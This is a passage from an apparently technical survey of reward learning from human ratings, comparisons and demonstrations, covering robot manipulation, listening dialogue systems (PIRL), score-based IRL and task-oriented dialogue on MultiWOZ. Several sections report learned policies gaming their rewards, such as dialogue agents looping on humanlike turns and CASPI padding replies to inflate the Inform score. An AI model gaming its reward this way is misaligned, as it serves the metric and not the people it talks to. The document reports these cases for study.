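
| Method | Apple, success | Apple, average score | Potato, success | Potato, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
| Thickness ratings only | 40% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
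| Whole-stroke scores only | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |
| Training only on the best steps | 0% | 1.0 | 80% | 5.2 |
| Both ratings, weighted | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |

The cloned and corrected policies learned from the same recordings, so all the extra information came from the expert. But the gain on apples, from three successes to five, could easily be chance because there were only five trials per result. The quality scores point the same way. The results also suggest that judgements can make performance worse if the program uses them badly, since three of the four ways of using them did worse than cloning alone on at least one vegetable or fruit.

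The ratings could not replace careful demonstrations. Lin and colleagues compared several ways of steering the knife to peel cucumbers, and a six-axis desktop controller gave the best peels. Guiding the arm by hand was more than three times as fast, and the peels were only slightly worse. But every attempt failed when the robot replayed the hand-guided motions, because the recordings did not capture how firmly the person had held the arm. Hand guidance might have helped the participants in the DemPref study, though it may produce unusable recordings for tasks that depend on contact forces.

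### One reward model for many robots

The reward models in FPL and the peeling study each cover one task. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a general reward model on more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. The model learns to predict progress in successful demonstrations, where progress is labelled as rising evenly from 0 at the first frame to 1 at the last. Failed attempts have no such labels, because nobody knows how much progress a robot has made when it drops a cup halfway, but comparing a failure with a success only requires knowing that the failure is worse.

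A program makes the comparisons in three ways:

- It prefers a successful attempt to a failed one, or an attempt with more recorded progress to one with less.
- It prefers a video of the requested task to a video of another task.
- It prefers a video played forwards to one in which part of the action runs backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

The people who recorded the data supplied the demonstrations and some labels of success or progress, but nobody compared pairs for this purpose. To test what the comparisons added, the researchers used recordings from robots and scenes outside the training data. The last column uses Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the model ranks every failed, partly successful and successful attempt correctly, and about 0 if it ranks them at random.

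| Training | Progress within successful attempts | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Comparisons added, no failures | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Comparisons with failures | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The first column shows the correlation between predicted reward and time. A model trained only on successful demonstrations scores well on this measure, since later frames nearly always show more progress. But it is much worse at recognising that an attempt has failed. Comparisons corrected much of this weakness, even when they used only altered or mismatched videos of successes.

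*RoboReward* approaches the same problem without comparisons. Its model scores a whole attempt from 1 to 5, and its training data includes failures made from successful attempts by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot. Without these invented failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 points to 1.45. Trained on the same data, Robometer ranked attempts slightly better than *RoboReward*'s models, with a tau of 0.55 against 0.47 to 0.50, so part of its larger lead elsewhere came from more varied data.

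Both models can train a real robot by reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues started from π0, an earlier relative of π0.5. Robometer's rewards raised π0's success on one task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward. RoboReward often gave full marks for picking up the wrong object, and that score ended the attempt. A person still reset the scene between attempts.

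In RoboReward's own tests, a person's judgement worked better as a reward than the model's scores. Success at moving a toy monkey rose from 5% to 50% with the model's scores and to 75% when a person marked each attempt as a success or failure. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80% with the model and to 90% with a person. These general models supplement demonstrations by letting robots practise with less supervision. Like the judges in RL-VLM-F and SPEAR, they measure only progress towards a stated goal.

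### Asking for a style by name

A user may want a robot to grip a mug near the base today and near the rim tomorrow. Neither grip ranks above the other, since each is correct when requested. Demonstrations labelled by style can teach a robot to follow such wishes without comparisons. In LIBERO-PeRM, the researchers chose 37 of these wishes and used a program to produce the demonstrations. After fine-tuning on these demonstrations, π0.5 scored 82.5% for satisfying wishes on familiar scenes, but 28.4% when the objects were arranged in layouts absent from training.

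The policy was also poor at combining wishes. After learning two separately, it scored only 25% on satisfying them together, worse than FPL did on the two pegs. When a wish conflicted with the task, the robot followed the task in 33% of trials, the wish in 29%, and neither in the rest. Li and colleagues have not tested any of this on a real robot, and all the wishes they used can be measured by a program.

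Labelling demonstrations by hand for every new task would take a lot of work. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) use labelled tasks to train a model both to act in a named style and to recognise that style in a recording. The model then labels the demonstrations of a new task and trains on them. In simulation, 96.4% of these labels were correct.

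On a real arm, the researchers transferred two pairs of styles to new tasks. They transferred near and wide paths around an obstacle from pick-and-place to pushing a bowl, and direct and bank shots from air hockey to billiards. The robot followed the requested style in 37 of 40 trials. A policy fine-tuned on the same new demonstrations without labels followed it in 21 of 40, about chance, although it completed the task almost as often. In a simulated test, shuffling the labels removed the benefit, so the policy was learning from the labels, not just the longer instructions.

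Hong and colleagues assume that the new demonstrations already contain every style on a fixed list. Their method lets a user control behaviour that someone has shown the robot, but it cannot determine which style a user prefers.

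## A listening dialogue system trained on the order of human ratings

Someone who tells an attentive listener about their day mainly wants to feel heard. Such a conversation has no goal that can be checked with a camera, unlike a robot's task of moving toast to a plate, where people may also care how the robot moves. Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012), in *Dialog Control via Preference-learning based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned a reward for a listening system from ratings of human conversations. Their method, preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning (PIRL), uses only the order of the ratings.

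### Why PIRL uses only the order

Listening, like counselling, has no state that marks success, so some developers have used ratings of whole dialogues as rewards. Sugiyama and colleagues point out that a harsh rater might give a dialogue 3 points and a lenient one 6, even if both agree on which dialogues are better. A program that treats ratings as rewards would learn a different reward, and therefore a different policy, from each rater.

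Classical IRL does not use ratings, but a developer must first discard the mediocre dialogues. Listening dialogues range gradually from good to bad, so wherever she draws the line, she will keep some mediocre ones. Discarding dialogues also loses useful information, because the program cannot learn the difference between passable and terrible dialogues if both are removed.

PIRL keeps every dialogue and looks for a reward that ranks them as the rater did. If a lenient rater gives two dialogues 6 and 3 and a harsh rater gives them 4 and 1, the comparison is the same. The rater scores each dialogue once, and the program forms the pairs. Earlier preference-based methods required much more work from people, who had to compare new policies in every round of training or compare individual actions.

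### The conversations and their raters

The dialogues came from Meguro, Higashinaka and colleagues (2010), in *Controlling Listening-oriented Dialogue using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They recruited ten listeners and 37 speakers, who chatted in Japanese by text for about ten minutes at a time. The speaker chose one of 20 topics, such as food, pets or work, and the listener was told to make it easy for the speaker to talk. In one dialogue, a speaker says they had curry for dinner, and the listener asks whether the speaker usually eats out.

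This produced 1,260 dialogues with an average of 28 utterances each. Two annotators labelled every sentence with one of 32 dialogue acts, such as a question about habits or a question about preferences. They agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

For PIRL, two people who had not taken part in the conversations rated each dialogue from 1 to 7 on how well they would have felt heard if they had been the speaker. Meguro and colleagues had used an outside rater instead of asking the speakers because two speakers who give the same score may not be equally satisfied.

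### From the order of ratings to a reward

In PIRL, the state s is the speaker's latest dialogue act and the action a is the listener's reply. The reward θ(s, s′) depends on how the speaker's act changes from one turn to the next. With 32 acts, the program has 1,024 such rewards to learn. It calculates the value of a reply by looking two steps ahead:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′|s, a) × [θ(s, s′) + γ × N(s′)]

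N(s′) = the largest value, over replies a′, of Σ P(s″|s′, a′) × θ(s′, s″)

P(s′|s, a) is the probability that the speaker's next act is s′, and γ is the discount. N(s′) is the expected reward for the following turn if the listener then makes the best reply. The score of a dialogue is the sum of these values over all the listener's replies:

score(dialogue) = Σ Q(s_t, a_t)

Training repeats four steps:

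1. Calculate Q from the current reward.
2. Score every training dialogue.
3. Find the pairs that the scores put in the opposite order to the ratings.
4. Change the reward to raise the score of the higher-rated dialogue in each of these pairs and lower the score of the other.

Suppose a speaker tells a story in each of two very short dialogues. In dialogue A, which the rater scored 6, the listener responds with a question. In dialogue B, which the rater scored 3, the listener responds by talking about themselves. After a question, the speaker tells more 80% of the time and only acknowledges the listener 20% of the time. After the listener talks about themselves, the speaker tells more 40% of the time and only acknowledges the listener 60% of the time. Once the speaker has given an acknowledgement, they are equally likely to tell more or acknowledge again, whatever the listener does.

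The program starts with a bad reward, which gives 1 point when the speaker goes from telling to acknowledging and nothing otherwise. Without discounting, A scores 0.68 and B scores 0.84, so the pair is in the wrong order. The gradient of each score is the expected number of times each transition occurs in the next two steps. The program changes the reward by the difference between the two gradients, multiplied by a step size, here 0.5.

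| Change in the speaker's act | Reward before | Expected count, A | Expected count, B | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling → telling | 0 | 1.12 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Telling → acknowledging | 1 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Acknowledging → telling | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Acknowledging → acknowledging | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

A now scores 0.92 and B scores 0.87. The policy chooses the reply with the highest value, so it asks a question, whereas before the update it would have talked about itself.

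The reward for acknowledging is still higher than the reward for telling more, but this pair will no longer change the rewards. PIRL's objective counts correctly ordered pairs, so a pair has no further effect once its order is correct, even by a tiny margin. The Bradley–Terry loss would keep widening the gap, though by less and less. The size of a gap in PIRL's scores is therefore a poor guide to how confident a rater would be.

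### How well PIRL ranked new dialogues

Sugiyama and colleagues compared PIRL with two other methods. Maximum-entropy IRL, which infers a reward that explains good demonstrations, used only dialogues rated 4 or higher. Reinforcement learning (RL) with profit sharing treated each dialogue's rating as a reward and shared it among the actions in that dialogue.

In the first test, the programs learned from one rater's scores and predicted how the other rater ordered different dialogues. PIRL trained on 700 sequences, while maximum-entropy IRL trained on the 113 with high ratings. The second test used only the 711 dialogues on which the two ratings differed by at most one point. The ratings differed by two points or more on the rest, which made up over 40% of the dialogues.

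Few of the human conversations had gone badly wrong, so the researchers added 200 random sequences of dialogue acts with the lowest rating, bringing the training data to 700 dialogues, 500 of them real. They used only pairs with ratings at least two points apart, because raters could easily reverse smaller differences on another day. If real dialogues differed this much as often in the training data as in the development data, about two thirds of the 149,515 training pairs paired a real dialogue with a random one. Such pairs show how real conversations differ from random sequences, which probably helps little in ranking real conversations against each other.

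PIRL put significantly more pairs in the right order than either alternative in both tests. The table also gives the correlation between each program's order and the rater's, and the average human rating of the 15 dialogues that each program scored highest and the 15 it scored lowest. A good program has a high average for its top 15 and a low one for its bottom 15. In the last row, one rater's scores stand in for a program's.

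| Method | All: correlation | All: top 15 | All: bottom 15 | Agreed: correlation | Agreed: top 15 | Agreed: bottom 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIRL | 0.200 | 4.66 | 3.46 | 0.363 | 5.06 | 3.86 |
| RL on ratings | 0.069 | 4.46 | 4.13 | 0.218 | 4.46 | 3.40 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | −0.001 | 3.80 | 3.60 | 0.285 | 4.66 | 3.93 |
| Human rater | 0.211 | 4.90 | 2.86 | 0.817 | 6.80 | 1.33 |

Maximum-entropy IRL did no better than chance across the full set of dialogues, which supports the argument against discarding mediocre ones. But it also had less than a sixth as many training sequences and none of the artificial bad ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from knowing the order and how much from having more data.

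PIRL's lead over RL is also hard to attribute to the use of order alone, because the two methods divide credit within a dialogue differently. Profit sharing gives credit to every action in a highly rated dialogue, including greetings that occur in nearly every dialogue. PIRL adjusts the reward until it ranks whole dialogues in the right order. In *Modeling User Satisfaction Transitions in Dialogues from Overall Ratings*, Higashinaka, Minami and colleagues addressed the division of credit separately. They trained one statistical model of dialogue-act sequences for each overall rating, then combined the models to find which rating each act in a dialogue was most related to.

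### Could PIRL replace a human rater?

PIRL's correlation with the second rater was 0.200, almost the same as the first rater's 0.211. Sugiyama and colleagues concluded that PIRL could serve as an "evaluation simulator", a program that judges dialogues in place of a person. Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami repeat the claim in *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control* (2012), as does Sugiyama in his thesis.

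The match reflects the raters more than PIRL. They often gave the same dialogue nearly opposite scores, such as 2 and 6, and ordered only 63% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance. Using the order removes differences in harshness, but the raters also disagreed about which dialogues were better. Sugiyama and colleagues suspect this was because most of the dialogues were similar in quality, so small differences in what the raters valued had a large effect.

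A correlation of 0.211 is also a low standard. If each rating consists of a judgement that both raters share plus independent noise, a program that captured the shared judgement perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.46 with either rater, more than twice what PIRL achieved.

On the dialogues where the raters agreed, PIRL did much worse than a person, with a correlation of 0.363 against 0.817. The human raters ordered 92.5% of those pairs the same way, while none of the programs got above 75%. The researchers note that the human figures are high partly because they selected the dialogues for agreement. Even so, good and bad conversations are easiest to tell apart in these cases, so a substitute for a rater ought to do well on them. PIRL was also worse than RL on ratings at finding poor conversations. The 15 dialogues it ranked lowest had an average rating of 3.86, compared with 3.40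 for RL on ratings, but with so few dialogues in each group, the difference could be chance.

Part of the gap may exist because PIRL used only the labels, while the raters could read the words. For example, a kind question about someone's family has the same label as an intrusive one.

### What happened when people judged similar systems

No user talked to a system trained with PIRL. The researchers tested how PIRL's reward ranked existing human conversations, but a policy trained on that reward would produce new ones. A reward that ranks existing behaviour well can still lead to a bad policy, as it did with Tien and colleagues' feeding robot. Sugiyama and colleagues planned a test with users, which Sugiyama still listed as future work in 2016.

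People did judge an earlier listening system that learned from the same conversations. Meguro and colleagues gave its policy two rewards, one based on a rater's scores and one for choosing the dialogue act most likely in human conversation. A second version had only the reward for likely acts. To make the output readable, 16 volunteers wrote sentences to fit the sequences of dialogue acts. Three judges then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they would have felt heard.

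| Source of the dialogue acts | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 6.07 |
| Human conversations | 5.22 |
| Ratings and likely acts | 3.76 |
| Random acts | 2.67 |
| Likely acts only | 1.16 |

Without the ratings, the system kept greeting the user, because the most common act after a greeting in the data is another greeting. The ratings ended this loop because greetings occur in good and bad conversations alike, so their reward from the ratings was only average. This is evidence that judgements can add something to demonstrations, but the loop also arose because the system always chose the most likely act. A system that sampled acts in proportion to their frequency in human conversations would not have got stuck in the same way.

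The volunteers found it easy to write natural sentences for the regular sequences that the rules produced, but harder for real human sequences, which probably explains why the rules' sequences beat the human ones.

In *Wizard of Oz experiment of listening-oriented dialogue control using POMDPs*, Meguro, Minami and colleagues (2012) then tested an improved version in live conversation. Fourteen people chatted about food with what they believed was a computer. A hidden operator converted their sentences into dialogue acts, and the program chose the acts for the reply. The operator then used templates to turn these acts into sentences.

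Users rated the system about as highly as one whose hand-written rules had taken experts months of analysis. They rated it significantly higher than the other statistical systems, including versions with only one of the two rewards. But a system that chose dialogue acts at random also did better than those one-reward versions. Meguro and colleagues suggest that the random system's longer replies were closer in length to the users' own and gave the operator more freedom to keep the conversation coherent. Even a live test therefore measured the operator's wording as well as the choice of dialogue acts. The system used the ratings directly as rewards and still worked despite the objection to doing so, at least with a single rater.

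### Fitting the scores instead of their order

PIRL discards the size of the difference between two ratings. Score-based IRL, which El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed and tested, keeps it. A person scores each trajectory as a whole, and the program finds the weights whose predicted totals come closest to the scores:

Loss(w) = Σ (score − w·Φ(trajectory))²

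Φ lists the trajectory's features, each added up over time with later steps counting for less. The calculation is ordinary linear regression. If three dialogues get scores of 3, 6 and 7, PIRL uses only their order, while score-based IRL also fits the gaps between them, the first of which is three times as wide as the second. Weighing a safe result against a gamble requires the sizes of those gaps, as in the example of the plate that sometimes breaks.

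El Asri and colleagues proved that the squared error of the learned reward is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of scored trajectories, so doubling the trajectories about halves the error. The proof assumes that scoring errors average out to zero. A consistently harsh rater breaks this assumption, and mixing raters could even reverse the order of two dialogues if, for example, a harsh rater gives a good dialogue 4 and a lenient one gives a worse dialogue 5. PIRL would have the same problem if it compared ratings across people, so it too needs pairs rated by a single person.

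In a simulation by Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (*Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, 2016), the method did well with coarse and noisy scores. A simulated judge scored 30 random routes across a satellite image in which roads were good and trees were bad. Even with only five possible scores, the policy earned over 80% of the best possible value on average, so a seven-point scale is probably not too coarse by itself. But the noise was random and did not represent two judges with different tastes.

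### Scores compared with demonstrations

El Asri and colleagues also measured how good demonstrations must be before they are more useful than scores. They generated 50 artificial tasks with 100 states each. A simulated demonstrator acted at random in some states and optimally in the rest. Two standard IRL methods, Projection and SCIRL, learned from the demonstrator's trajectories alone, while score-based IRL also received a noisy whole-number score for each trajectory. The table shows the share of states in which the demonstrator had to act optimally for each standard method to match score-based IRL.

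| Number of trajectories | Projection | SCIRL |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60% | 40% |
| 500 | 80% | 55% |

The scores were worth collecting only below these levels, since above them demonstrations alone were enough. More data raised the levels, because further scores reduced the regression error while further poor demonstrations repeated the same bad choices. The features matched the true reward exactly in these tasks, which cannot be expected in a real dialogue system.

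### Scored telephone calls

*Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2012) gives an example from real calls in which the features do not match. It used 740 calls to a system that booked technicians' visits for customers with faulty landlines. The system chose whether to speak in a neutral, calm or dynamic style. No expert could demonstrate the right style, because nobody knew which one customers would prefer. Users scored their calls from −1 to 1.

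The researchers fitted the reward to 540 calls and tested it on the other 200, where its predictions were off by 0.29 on average. When they replaced the users' scores with a formula based on facts the system had recorded, such as the number of turns and whether the task was complete, the error fell to 0.07. Most of the error therefore came from things users cared about but the system did not record. Some users accepted an appointment other than the one they wanted and gave the call a low score, but the system recorded these calls as successful bookings. The learned reward rated these calls too high and real successes too low.

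El Asri and colleagues suggested that it might be better to preserve the ranking of the dialogues, as PIRL does, than to match their scores. Ranking would not have solved this problem, though, because if a wanted and an unwanted appointment look identical in the recorded data, no reward based on those data can rank one above the other.

The 2016 paper then describes training a policy to negotiate an appointment with a simulated user. A model fitted to people's ratings of 1,734 real dialogues calculated the scores from the number of turns, speech recognition problems and task completion. The program learned a reward from simulated dialogues in which the system had acted at random, then used that reward to train the policy.

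| Policy | Predicted rating (1–10) | Turns | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 8.27 | 6.5 | 0.88 |
| Score-based IRL, 500 dialogues | 8.37 | 5.6 | 0.80 |
| Score-based IRL, 1,500 dialogues | 8.45 | 4.8 | 0.79 |

Task completion here measures how well the chosen time suited both sides, not just whether they agreed on one. The learned policy accepted slightly worse appointments to save almost two turns, a trade-off that the hand-written policy's designers would have had to guess. It learned this without any good demonstrations. But the gain in predicted rating was small, and the same model supplied the training scores and rated the result, so the experiment shows an improvement only by that model's ratings. Real users might care more about getting a convenient appointment.

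## Booking and information dialogues with learned rewards

Unlike a listening conversation, a hotel booking has a result that a program can check, for example by testing whether the hotel has the four stars and free parking the caller wanted. But the check comes only at the end and doesn't show which turn was the mistake. Researchers have therefore learned rewards for single turns, some from demonstrations and others from ranked dialogues, often using the same collection of conversations.

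### MultiWOZ and its measures

For *MultiWOZ*, Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) collected 10,438 written conversations between a tourist and a clerk at an information centre, both played by crowd workers. The tourist followed a goal, such as finding a four-star hotel with free wifi and booking it for three people and five nights. The clerk searched a database through a form, which recorded what the tourist had asked for so far. Some goals were impossible at first, so the tourist had to try an alternative. The conversations cover seven domains, including restaurants, trains and taxis, and workers labelled the clerks' dialogue acts.

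Many researchers test their systems on these recorded conversations. At each turn, the system receives the real conversation so far and writes the clerk's next reply. Three automatic measures then score the replies:

- Inform is the share of dialogues in which the last venue or train offered in each domain meets the tourist's constraints.
- Success is the share in which the system also gave every detail the tourist needed to request, such as a phone number.
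- BLEU measures how closely the wording overlaps with the human clerk's.

The Combined Score is (Inform + Success) / 2 + BLEU, so a system with 85% Inform, 75% Success and a BLEU of 18 gets 98. Because each turn starts from the human clerk's previous replies, the system never has to recover from its own mistakes. It can also lose points for naming a hotel one turn earlier or later than the clerk did.

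### A reward learned from human clerks

In *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019) used MultiWOZ as a set of demonstrations. The usual hand-written reward in their tests gave 80 points for success, −40 for failure and −1 for each turn. To calculate it, a developer must know the user's goal, which real callers rarely state in full. The penalty per turn can also make a system end dialogues too soon. One system trained on this reward finished in about three turns but succeeded in only 29% of dialogues.

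Their method, GDPL, learns a reward f(s, a) for each turn. The state s contains the user's latest dialogue acts, the system's previous ones, the constraints so far and the number of matches in the database. The action a is the set of dialogue acts in the system's reply. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The program adjusts f to increase (average f over the clerks' turns) − (average f over the policy's turns).
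2. The policy talks to a simulated user and trains on the reward f(s, a) − log π(a|s), whose second term favours less predictable replies.

The first step trains f as a discriminator, a network that separates human turns from machine ones. As in maximum-entropy IRL, this raises the weight of whatever is more common in the demonstrations than in the policy's behavior. If the policy books a table without asking for the number of guests in 5% of its turns, and the clerks do so in 0.1% of theirs, the first step lowers f for such turns and the policy learns to avoid them.

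The table shows results with a simulated user that followed hand-written rules. The policy in the first row used the same network and training algorithm as GDPL's policy.

| Source of the reward | When the policy receives it | Turns | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Mostly at the end | 9.8 | 59.1% |
| Earlier method that judges whole dialogues | At the end | 12.5 | 61.2% |
| GDPL, rewards added up | At the end | 7.5 | 76.4% |
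| GDPL | At every turn | 7.6 | 86.5% |
| Human conversations | – | 7.4 | 75.0% |

Giving the learned reward at every turn instead of as a single sum raised success by 10 percentage points. The other 17 points of GDPL's lead over the hand-written reward probably come from what the learned reward measures. The human figure is a poor standard because the people playing tourists may have forgotten to ask for some details in their goals.

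GDPL's lead depended on the simulated user. With a second simulator, a neural network that often gave unreasonable replies, GDPL succeeded in 19.7% of dialogues and the policy trained with the hand-written reward in 18.3%. No people talked to either system, but crowd workers read pairs of dialogues from the first simulator and judged GDPL more successful than the other policy in 59 of 100 pairs and less successful in 10.

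### What the discriminator contributes

This training is adversarial, meaning that f and the policy train against each other. Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues (2023), in *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?*, examined what this adds by removing the policy's turns from the first step, so that f learned only to give human turns high scores. The policy then produced many loops. In one, the system keeps asking "Would you like to try abc restaurant?" while the user keeps requesting details of that restaurant. Every humanlike turn earned a reward, so repeating one indefinitely earned the most. In full GDPL, a repeated turn soon becomes more common in the policy's dialogues than in the clerks', and its reward falls.

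Meguro and colleagues' listening system got stuck in greetings for a related reason. The loops also resemble the exploits that Ibarz and colleagues saw with frozen reward models.

Shimoyama and colleagues replaced the adversarial training with a fixed reward, fitted once by contrasting human turns with random ones. They added a penalty of 30,000 points for repeating a state-action pair. In simulation, this method had a higher success rate than GDPL, whose performance declined after the tenth of 50 rounds. GDPL had increasingly responded that nothing matched the request, which led the simulated user to end the dialogue. The researchers attribute this to mode collapse, the tendency of adversarial training to settle on a few outputs.

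Preventing loops is therefore one important effect of the discriminator, but the experiment can't show that it is the only one. The version that looped had no examples of bad turns, while the replacement had both random turns and the penalty. Li, Lee and colleagues (2020) had already trained a discriminator before using it as a reward in *Guided Dialogue Policy Learning without Adversarial Learning in the Loop*. They also reported a high success rate, and separating the two stages let them use a wider range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

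### Rewards fitted to ranked dialogues

Behaviour cloning gives every turn equal weight. A clerk's "have a great trip" counts as much as the turn that books the train, and it occurs in far more conversations. Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong (2021), in *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue*, addressed this with CASPI, which works out how much each turn contributes:

1. Ten models learn to copy the clerks, each from a different part of the data. Throughout training, they write replies for conversations they have not learned from, which produces dialogues of varying quality.
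2. A program scores each dialogue with a formula close to the Combined Score.
3. A reward model gives each turn a value between 0 and 1, and the program fits these values to pairs of scored dialogues.
4. A new policy copies the human clerks, with the learned rewards as weights.

CASPI's ranking came from an automatic metric, not from people. In the version that worked best, the chance of preferring dialogue A to dialogue B is R(A) / (R(A) + R(B)), where R is the sum of a dialogue's turn rewards. Training moves this chance towards A's share of the two dialogues' total score. If A scores 150 and B scores 100, the target is 0.6. CASPI therefore uses the sizes of the scores, which PIRL discards.

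In one conversation about a train, the learned rewards were 0.06 for asking which day, 0.13 for offering a train, 0.23 for booking it and 0.02 for saying goodbye. The booking got the most weight and the farewell the least, although the metric had scored only whole dialogues.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, ranked more than two dialogues at a time, again by the automatic Combined Score. Their RewardNet matches each dialogue's share of the total reward to its share of the total score. RewardMLE uses only the order of the scores, multiplying the probability that the best dialogue beats all the others by the probability that the second-best beats those that remain, and so on. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and the usual exponential form, the correct order has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49. With only two dialogues, RewardMLE in this form is the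 Bradley–Terry model.

CASPI, RewardNet and RewardMLE can all build on MinTL, a language model that learns by copying the clerks. Feng and colleagues ran all three on the same data and averaged the results of five runs of each. MinTL's figures come from its own paper.

| Method | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinTL, all turns weighted equally | 84.9% | 74.9% | 17.9 | 97.8 |
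| CASPI, two dialogues at a time | 91.4% | 82.8% | 17.7 | 104.8 |
| RewardNet, three at a time | 92.8% | 84.3% | 17.7 | 106.3 |
| RewardMLE, five at a time | 91.5% | 83.4% | 19.0 | 106.4 |

Weighting the turns accounts for most of the improvement. Learning from the order alone worked about as well as learning from the scores, which supports PIRL's approach, although the two versions also differed in other settings. The gain from ranking more dialogues at once is less certain, because the reported results for CASPI vary. Ramachandran and colleagues had reported a median of 108.1, and the two CASPI results differ by more than CASPI and RewardMLE do in the table.

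Learned rewards also reduced the number of training conversations needed. RewardMLE reached a Combined Score of 100.2 when trained on 20% of the conversations, which was higher than MinTL's score when trained on all of them.

### What the automatic ranking misses

Researchers used the same measures to rank the training dialogues and test the finished systems, so a higher score doesn't guarantee a better conversation. When Ramachandran and colleagues trained CASPI on little data, it sometimes booked a taxi before asking for the destination. At other times it filled its replies with details the user hadn't requested, which keeps the Inform score from falling.

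A version of CASPI trained on 5% of the data had beaten DAMD, an older system trained on all of it, on two of the three automatic measures, but people found CASPI's replies less appropriate. The researchers then had a person score pairs of replies for 40 dialogues, combined these scores with the automatic ones, and retrained the system. Its replies became more fluent and about as appropriate as DAMD's. The experiment suggests that a few human comparisons can correct a metric, though only three people judged the result, on 24 dialogues.

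Feng and colleagues had ten people rate replies for 50 turns, and their method scored higher than CASPI for both appropriateness and fluency. These were single replies in recorded conversations, so the ratings don't measure how well the system would handle a whole dialogue.

### No direct contest between the two routes

GDPL's 86.5% success rate and RewardNet's 84.3% measure different things. GDPL chose dialogue acts in conversation with a simulated user, while RewardNet wrote replies to recorded conversations. The term "Inform" also has different meanings. In GDPL's tests it refers to the details that users request, while in MultiWOZ's own measures it refers to whether the venue fits the user's criteria.

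Scores from recorded conversations can also be hard to compare. In *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) re-evaluated 13 systems and concluded that their published scores were not directly comparable. Before scoring, researchers replace names and numbers with placeholders, and these 13 systems did so in five ways. Only 17.5% of the reference replies with placeholders were identical in all versions. Nekvinda and Dušek also found that 174 of the 1,000 test goals appear in the training or validation data, so a system can do well partly by memorising.

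Feng and colleagues argue that rankings have two advantages over IRL. First, a reward that explains why one dialogue is better than another might train a system to outperform the clerks, as T-REX outperformed its demonstrators. Second, IRL often alternates between retraining the policy and the reward, which takes a lot of compute with a language model. Shimoyama and colleagues' fixed reward weakens the second argument, and neither group compared the two methods in the same test.

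### Asking callers only when unsure

GDPL, CASPI and the methods of Feng and colleagues all learn from recordings. The method in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) instead learned from live calls by paid crowd workers to a telephone system that recommended restaurants in Cambridge. The callers had set tasks, and after a call the system could ask whether they had found all the information they were looking for.

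Asking callers to rate every call annoys them, and their ratings are unreliable because they forget parts of their task. Su and colleagues therefore trained a success estimator together with the policy. A neural network, trained on 8,565 earlier calls without ratings, compresses each call into 64 numbers. A Gaussian process then compares the call with calls already rated and estimates the chance of success. After an initial period in which it asks more often, the system asks for a rating only if that chance is between 15% and 85%. Otherwise it uses the estimate. The policy receives 20 points for success and loses 1 for each turn, so the method, unlike GDPL and CASPI, does not determine which turns contributed to success.

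Over three runs of 850 calls each, the system asked for 454 ratings, or about 151 per run, which is 82% fewer than if it had asked after every call. Between calls 500 and 850, callers reported success 90.9% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a system that used a rating from every call, a significant difference. Between calls 400 and 500, the figures were 91.7% and 90.7%, which did not differ significantly. Su and colleagues suggest that their estimator did better because it allows for mistaken ratings, while the other system treated every rating as correct.

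However, the estimator classified too many calls as successful. Among the calls for which it didn't request a rating, it recognised nearly all the successes but only 52% of the 204 failures.

People provided the ratings, but each rating was a yes or no about a single call. Su and colleagues rejected comparisons between dialogues as too costly, citing PIRL, although PIRL's raters had scored each dialogue only once. Comparisons would also be a poor fit for a telephone service, because a caller usually has only one conversation to judge.

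### Agents built on large language models

By 2025, researchers were testing language models as customer-service agents that look up accounts and change orders themselves. In τ-bench, a widely used test, a second language model plays the customer. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a program counts the agent as successful only if the final database matches the single correct outcome and the agent's replies contain the required information. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), includes telephone support tasks in which the customer can also use tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025).

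Such a check can replace a learned reward for task success. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) still judges trained agents on τ²-Bench this way. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), an AI developer must build the entire customer-service agent. The developer's score is the agent's average result on similar tasks, minus a penalty for overspending.

Assigning credit to single turns remains difficult. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* that naively designed rewards for each turn made an agent up to 14 percentage points worse. They use recorded attempts to measure how well each kind of reward separates success from failure, and adjust the rewards accordingly. Like CASPI, their method uses automatic judgements of whole dialogues to decide what single turns are worth.

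Learned rewards may still be useful for qualities that a database doesn't record. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) combines a reward for task success with a per-turn reward for replies that evoke positive emotions.

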